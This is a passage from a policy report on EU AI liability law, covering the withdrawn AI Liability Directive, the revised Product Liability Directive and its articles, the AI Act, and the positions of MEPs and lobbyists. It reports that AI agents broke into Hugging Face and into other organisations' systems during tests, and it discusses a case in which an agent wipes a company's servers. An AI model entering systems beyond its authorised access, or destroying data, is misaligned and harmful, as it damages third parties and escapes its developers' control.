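Events outside the Parliament revived the dispute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's agents also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI governance, in October. Uuk said that van Sparrentak, Benifei, Voss and others saw gaps in the law that left people and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments went wrong.

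Members asked the Commission in a written question to revive the AILD, and the subject came up again on 22 October in a plenary debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered AI testing and development. She told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Donald Trump. Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with liability requirements as one element.

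Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, said that Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. She argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Síkela, answering for the Commission, blamed the Council and said that the AI Act and the revised PLD already covered certain aspects of liability.

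Van Sparrentak also compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. She said that nobody calls such a charger innovative and that the manufacturer has to pay. But the comparison supports strict product liability, which was never part of the AILD.

The break-ins are also a weak argument for the 2022 text. The AILD was open to businesses, so a company such as Hugging Face could have brought a claim. But Article 3 gave access to evidence only for high-risk AI systems, and an agent in a hacking test would probably not have counted as one. The Article 4 presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Hugging Face would still have had to show that the developer was at fault, for example because it had failed to isolate the test properly. Van Sparrentak's broader act would fit these incidents better than the directive Agius Saliba wants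 to revive.

Some of the pressure for new rules now comes from the industry. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. CCIA Europe appears not to have responded publicly to the new calls, and its last known position on the AILD dates from February 2025, when it welcomed the withdrawal.

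The liberal Renew group, to which Hahn belongs, held a seminar in November on harm to children from AI chatbots. Its announcement, Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), refers to gaps in EU laws protecting children online. The seminar shows renewed interest in responsibility for AI harm, but not that the group has changed its mind about the AILD.

### Whether the AI Act is enough

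At a summit in Dublin in mid-October 2026, Virkkunen said repeatedly that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. This is defensible as a claim about supervision. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from companies that make general-purpose AI models and to fine them. Within about three weeks the Commission had begun asking companies about their safety practices. According to Uuk, these companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

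It does not answer the calls for liability rules. Benifei told Tech Policy Press that a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that the withdrawal left victims with the problem of proving fault and causation. If the AI Office fined a developer over a break-in, the company whose systems the agents had entered would still have to sue for its losses. *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA, adds that small businesses and citizens who adopt AI bear most of the risk, and calls for a single set of European liability rules.

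The AI Act is not fully in force. This makes one argument that opponents of the AILD could make less persuasive, namely that prevention is better than compensation and that strong enforcement of the act would leave fewer victims. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council approved an "omnibus" law amending the act. According to the Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), the changes kept the law's main provisions, but Stanciuc notes that they delayed a core part of it. Voss has also criticised the enforcement of the rules that do apply.

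The delay also weakens Schwab's case for waiting. In February 2025 he wanted two years of experience with the AI Act before deciding on liability, and some of that experience will now come later. The delay could also affect lawsuits, because a victim suing under national law may be able to cite a breach of the AI Act as evidence of fault, but only if the duty breached was already in force.

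## What the revised Product Liability Directive covers and leaves out

The Commission and CCIA Europe have both pointed to the revised PLD as a reason to manage without the AILD. This argument is strong when a defective AI product injures someone. But the revised PLD does little for people who lose money or opportunities because of an AI system, and companies cannot use it to recover their own losses.

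### Who can claim, for what and against whom

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software (Article 4(1)). Software is covered whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer (recital 13). Information is not a product, so an e-book containing bad advice falls outside the directive.

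Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (recital 14). If a toy company builds a volunteer's free code into a toy and the code injures a child, the company is liable, not the volunteer (recital 15).

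Under Article 5, only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Article 6 limits the damage that counts:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim also uses the data for work.

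Someone who suffers such damage can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves (recital 24).

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7). Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements and how any ability to keep learning affects it. The test concerns safety, so a translation app is not defective merely because it translates badly.

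Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, along with the maker of any defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can also sue the company that stores and ships the product. A company that substantially modifies a product, perhaps by retraining an AI system for a new purpose, becomes a manufacturer.

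A distributor is liable only if no responsible business in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. The directive does not include businesses that merely use a defective AI system among those it makes liable.

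### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault (Article 10(1)). If she presents a plausible claim, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal (Article 9). The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

A claimant can use the disclosure right in Article 9 of the revised directive only after she has sued, and only against the companies she is suing. Article 3 of the AILD had neither limit. National law may allow more disclosure. But Article 9 applies to every product, while the AILD's disclosure rules applied only to high-risk AI.

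A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage (Article 10(2)). If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage (Article 10(3)).

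Article 10(4) is the most important presumption for AI. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She must argue that the difficulty exists, but she need not explain how the AI system works (recital 48). The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Article 10(4) is more useful to an injured person than Article 4 of the AILD, which would still have required her to establish fault and prove that the system's output caused the damage.

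### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects in software, updates and related digital services that the manufacturer still controls, and for missing updates that the product needed to stay safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour through later learning also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes (recital 32).

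The "development risk" defence in Article 11(1)(e) is the one most likely to matter for AI. It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will do, so courts will have to decide whether an unforeseen failure was also undiscoverable. Article 18 allows countries to remove this defence, within limits.

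A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's carelessness can, for example if she ignored a security update (Article 13). A contract cannot exclude liability to her (Article 15). She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible (Article 16). Her right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear (Article 17). A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

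### What CCIA Europe won and lost

The table compares what CCIA Europe requested between 2021 and 2023 with the final text.

| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final directive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | No standalone software; failing that, exemptions for information and open source | Covers all software, but exempts information and non-commercial open source | Lost the main point, won the exemptions |
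| Psychological harm | No cover; later, only serious harm certified by medical experts | Covers medically recognised harm; recital 21 refers to certification and effects on general health | Won the fallback |
| Lost data | No cover; later, only irreversible losses above €1,000 | No minimum sum, but no cover for work data | Partly won |
| Marketplaces | No strict liability | Liability only under the conditions in Article 8(4) | Mostly won |
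| Disclosure | A right for defendants to request evidence; protection of trade secrets | Includes both | Won |
| Burden of proof | Presumption only with excessive complexity and a "substantial likelihood" of a defect | Requires excessive difficulty and a likely defect | Partly won |
| Updates | Liability only during the software's intended lifecycle; no new time limit after an update | Liability while the manufacturer keeps control; ordinary updates do not restart the ten years | Lost the first, won the second |

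CCIA Europe therefore lost the argument over whether software is a product but got many of the limits it wanted. In December 2023, it called the closer match with the Digital Services Act on marketplaces "a positive step". Getting these limits does not prove that its lobbying worked, because Parliament had already proposed several of them, including the medical certificate, and CCIA Europe was asking negotiators to keep them.

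The compromise did not satisfy critics on the other side either. In *Product Liability Directive*, a statement for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) welcomed the inclusion of software but said the law "fails to protect people from harms".

### Three cases

If a robot lawnmower stops recognising bare feet after a software update and injures its owner, she can sue the manufacturer under the revised PLD for her medical bills and lost pay, but not for the price of the mower. A court may well find that the mower obviously malfunctioned and presume that it was defective. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arrived with the update.

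The AILD would have added little to this claim. It might have mattered if the mower worked properly but a gardening company had carelessly run it in a crowded park. A passer-by who lost a toe would have to sue the company under national fault law. The AILD could have helped her show that the company's carelessness had affected what the mower did.

The 55-year-old job applicant whom the recruitment system marked down has no claim under the revised PLD for discrimination or lost wages. If the rejection caused a medically recognised depression, the directive would cover that kind of damage. She would still have to persuade a court that a biased scoring system is unsafe, when "unfair" is a much more natural description. In practice she must rely on national fault law, equal-treatment law or perhaps data protection law.

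Of the three victims, she lost the most when the Commission withdrew the AILD. The directive would have let her seek the training records before suing, and could have spared her from proving that the faulty data lowered her score.

If an AI agent enters a company's servers and wipes them, as might have happened in the break-ins of 2026, the company cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive because it is not a natural person. It has to claim under national fault law, or under its contract with the developer if it has one.

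Its customers might have a stronger claim. A customer whose private photographs were on the servers could claim if the agent destroyed them, but not if it only copied them or if a free backup left her with no loss. Article 11(1)(a) could also defeat her claim, because it protects a manufacturer that has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer testing an unreleased agent outside the EU would have a good chance of succeeding with that defence.

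The AILD would have been open to the company but would probably have helped it little, for the same reasons as with Hugging Face.

### Chatbots and general-purpose models

The directive covers AI systems but excludes services unless they are tied to a product (recital 17). A chatbot running on its provider's servers has features of both a product and a service. The European Law Institute, a non-profit whose earlier proposals helped to shape the directive, suggests in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) asking who is really using the software, based on who chose the tool, decides when to run it, enters the prompts and checks the output. For a consumer chatbot, this is normally the customer, so the chatbot is a product. A lawyer who drafts a brief with generative AI is providing a service to the client.

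The institute calls this test tentative, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide the question. The test is sensible because it treats a chatbot much as the law treats a car. A company that sells a car supplies a product, while a taxi firm that drives passengers in one supplies a service.

The exemption for information is harder to apply. In 2021 the court ruled that product liability does not cover harmful advice printed in a newspaper. The institute would extend that protection to content that an AI system only displays, but not to content it generates. In its example, a home remedy tells readers to leave a horseradish poultice on the skin for eight hours instead of eight minutes. A social media platform would be protected if its feed showed a user's mistyped recipe, but could be liable if its own AI wrote the recipe. A court could still decide that a chatbot's answer is also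 information, although that would exempt much of what chatbots do.

Harm from general-purpose language models can probably fall within the directive, but the list of damage in Article 6 excludes much of it. The list leaves out pure economic loss, such as money lost by following bad investment advice, and anxiety that falls short of a medical condition. Manipulation and discrimination often cause no damage that the article covers.

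The clearest example of a case the directive covers is a user who is badly injured in a suicide attempt that a companion chatbot encouraged. The claimant must still show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. National law decides how far the user's own act breaks that causal link. In 2022 Mathilde Adjutor of CCIA Europe warned that developers might become liable for software's effect on users' mental health, and she was probably right about serious harm of this kind.

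### Is national law enough?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for JURI, found both directives inadequate. It argues that victims still need expensive litigation to prove a defect under the revised PLD, which was the main weakness of the old one. The new presumptions may not help much because their vague wording leaves a lot to individual judges. One court might hold a manufacturer liable on little more than proof of damage, while a stricter one might reject the same claim.

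Bertolini also argues that software which misses a tumour on a scan performs badly but is not unsafe, so the directive does not cover it. This is open to dispute. The European Law Institute treats cancer-detection software as a product and leaves national courts to decide how much accuracy the public may expect. Article 7(2)(i) also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so. A patient could argue that diagnostic software is such a product.

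Bertolini's study does not support reviving the AILD as the Commission wrote it. Bertolini thought that claimants would have to prove too much to benefit from the AILD's presumption and that courts would probably turn to more familiar national rules. In Bertolini's view, keeping the text unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because it could obstruct a better law.

Bertolini's preferred law would impose strict liability on one operator of each high-risk AI system, normally whoever controls and profits from it. The operator would pay the victim, insure against the risk and recover money from others in the supply chain where appropriate. The job applicant could gain a great deal if the law covered lost earnings, but the company with the wiped servers would gain nothing unless the agent counted as high-risk.

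The opposing view, roughly that of the lawyer Peter Craddock, is that national law already produces similar results. Some of Bertolini's analysis supports this view. Bertolini accepts that general liability law is flexible enough, in theory, to deal with new kinds of harm, and says the revised PLD's presumptions mostly codify what judges were already doing.

But Bertolini did not think those results were good. Few people sued under the old PLD and fewer won. Craddock's view is more convincing for physical injuries than for the job applicant. Courts have long experience of inferring defects from accidents, but the applicant may have no affordable way to find out what the software did.

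### Transposition at the deadline

Many member states will probably miss the transposition deadline of 9 December 2026. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a 24 June survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, found that only Hungary had finished, with a law adopted on 16 December 2025. Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published drafts. Thirteen countries had taken no significant public steps: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, France, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Slovenia and Spain. Some may have acted since.

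The Bundestag scheduled its vote on Germany's new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and adopted the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). On 1 December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new rules would apply from 9 December. Austria is late. Its consultation closed on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

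A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, victims will have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions already differ, even though Article 3 generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than the directive. According to Faegre Drinker, the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test in Article 10(4), which could make the presumption easier to use. Finland also rejects the development risk defence, as the directive permits.

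The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out products launched that day. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not expressly cover software.

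For AI, it will be hard to tell whether the old or new rules apply. A chatbot released in 2025 starts under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, counts as a new release (recital 40), so the new rules would probably apply from then on. Providers update their models often, and courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

The trial period that CCIA Europe and its allies asked for in January 2025 will be slow. Claims under the new rules will build up gradually as new products replace old ones, and Article 20 does not require the Commission to evaluate the directive until December 2030.
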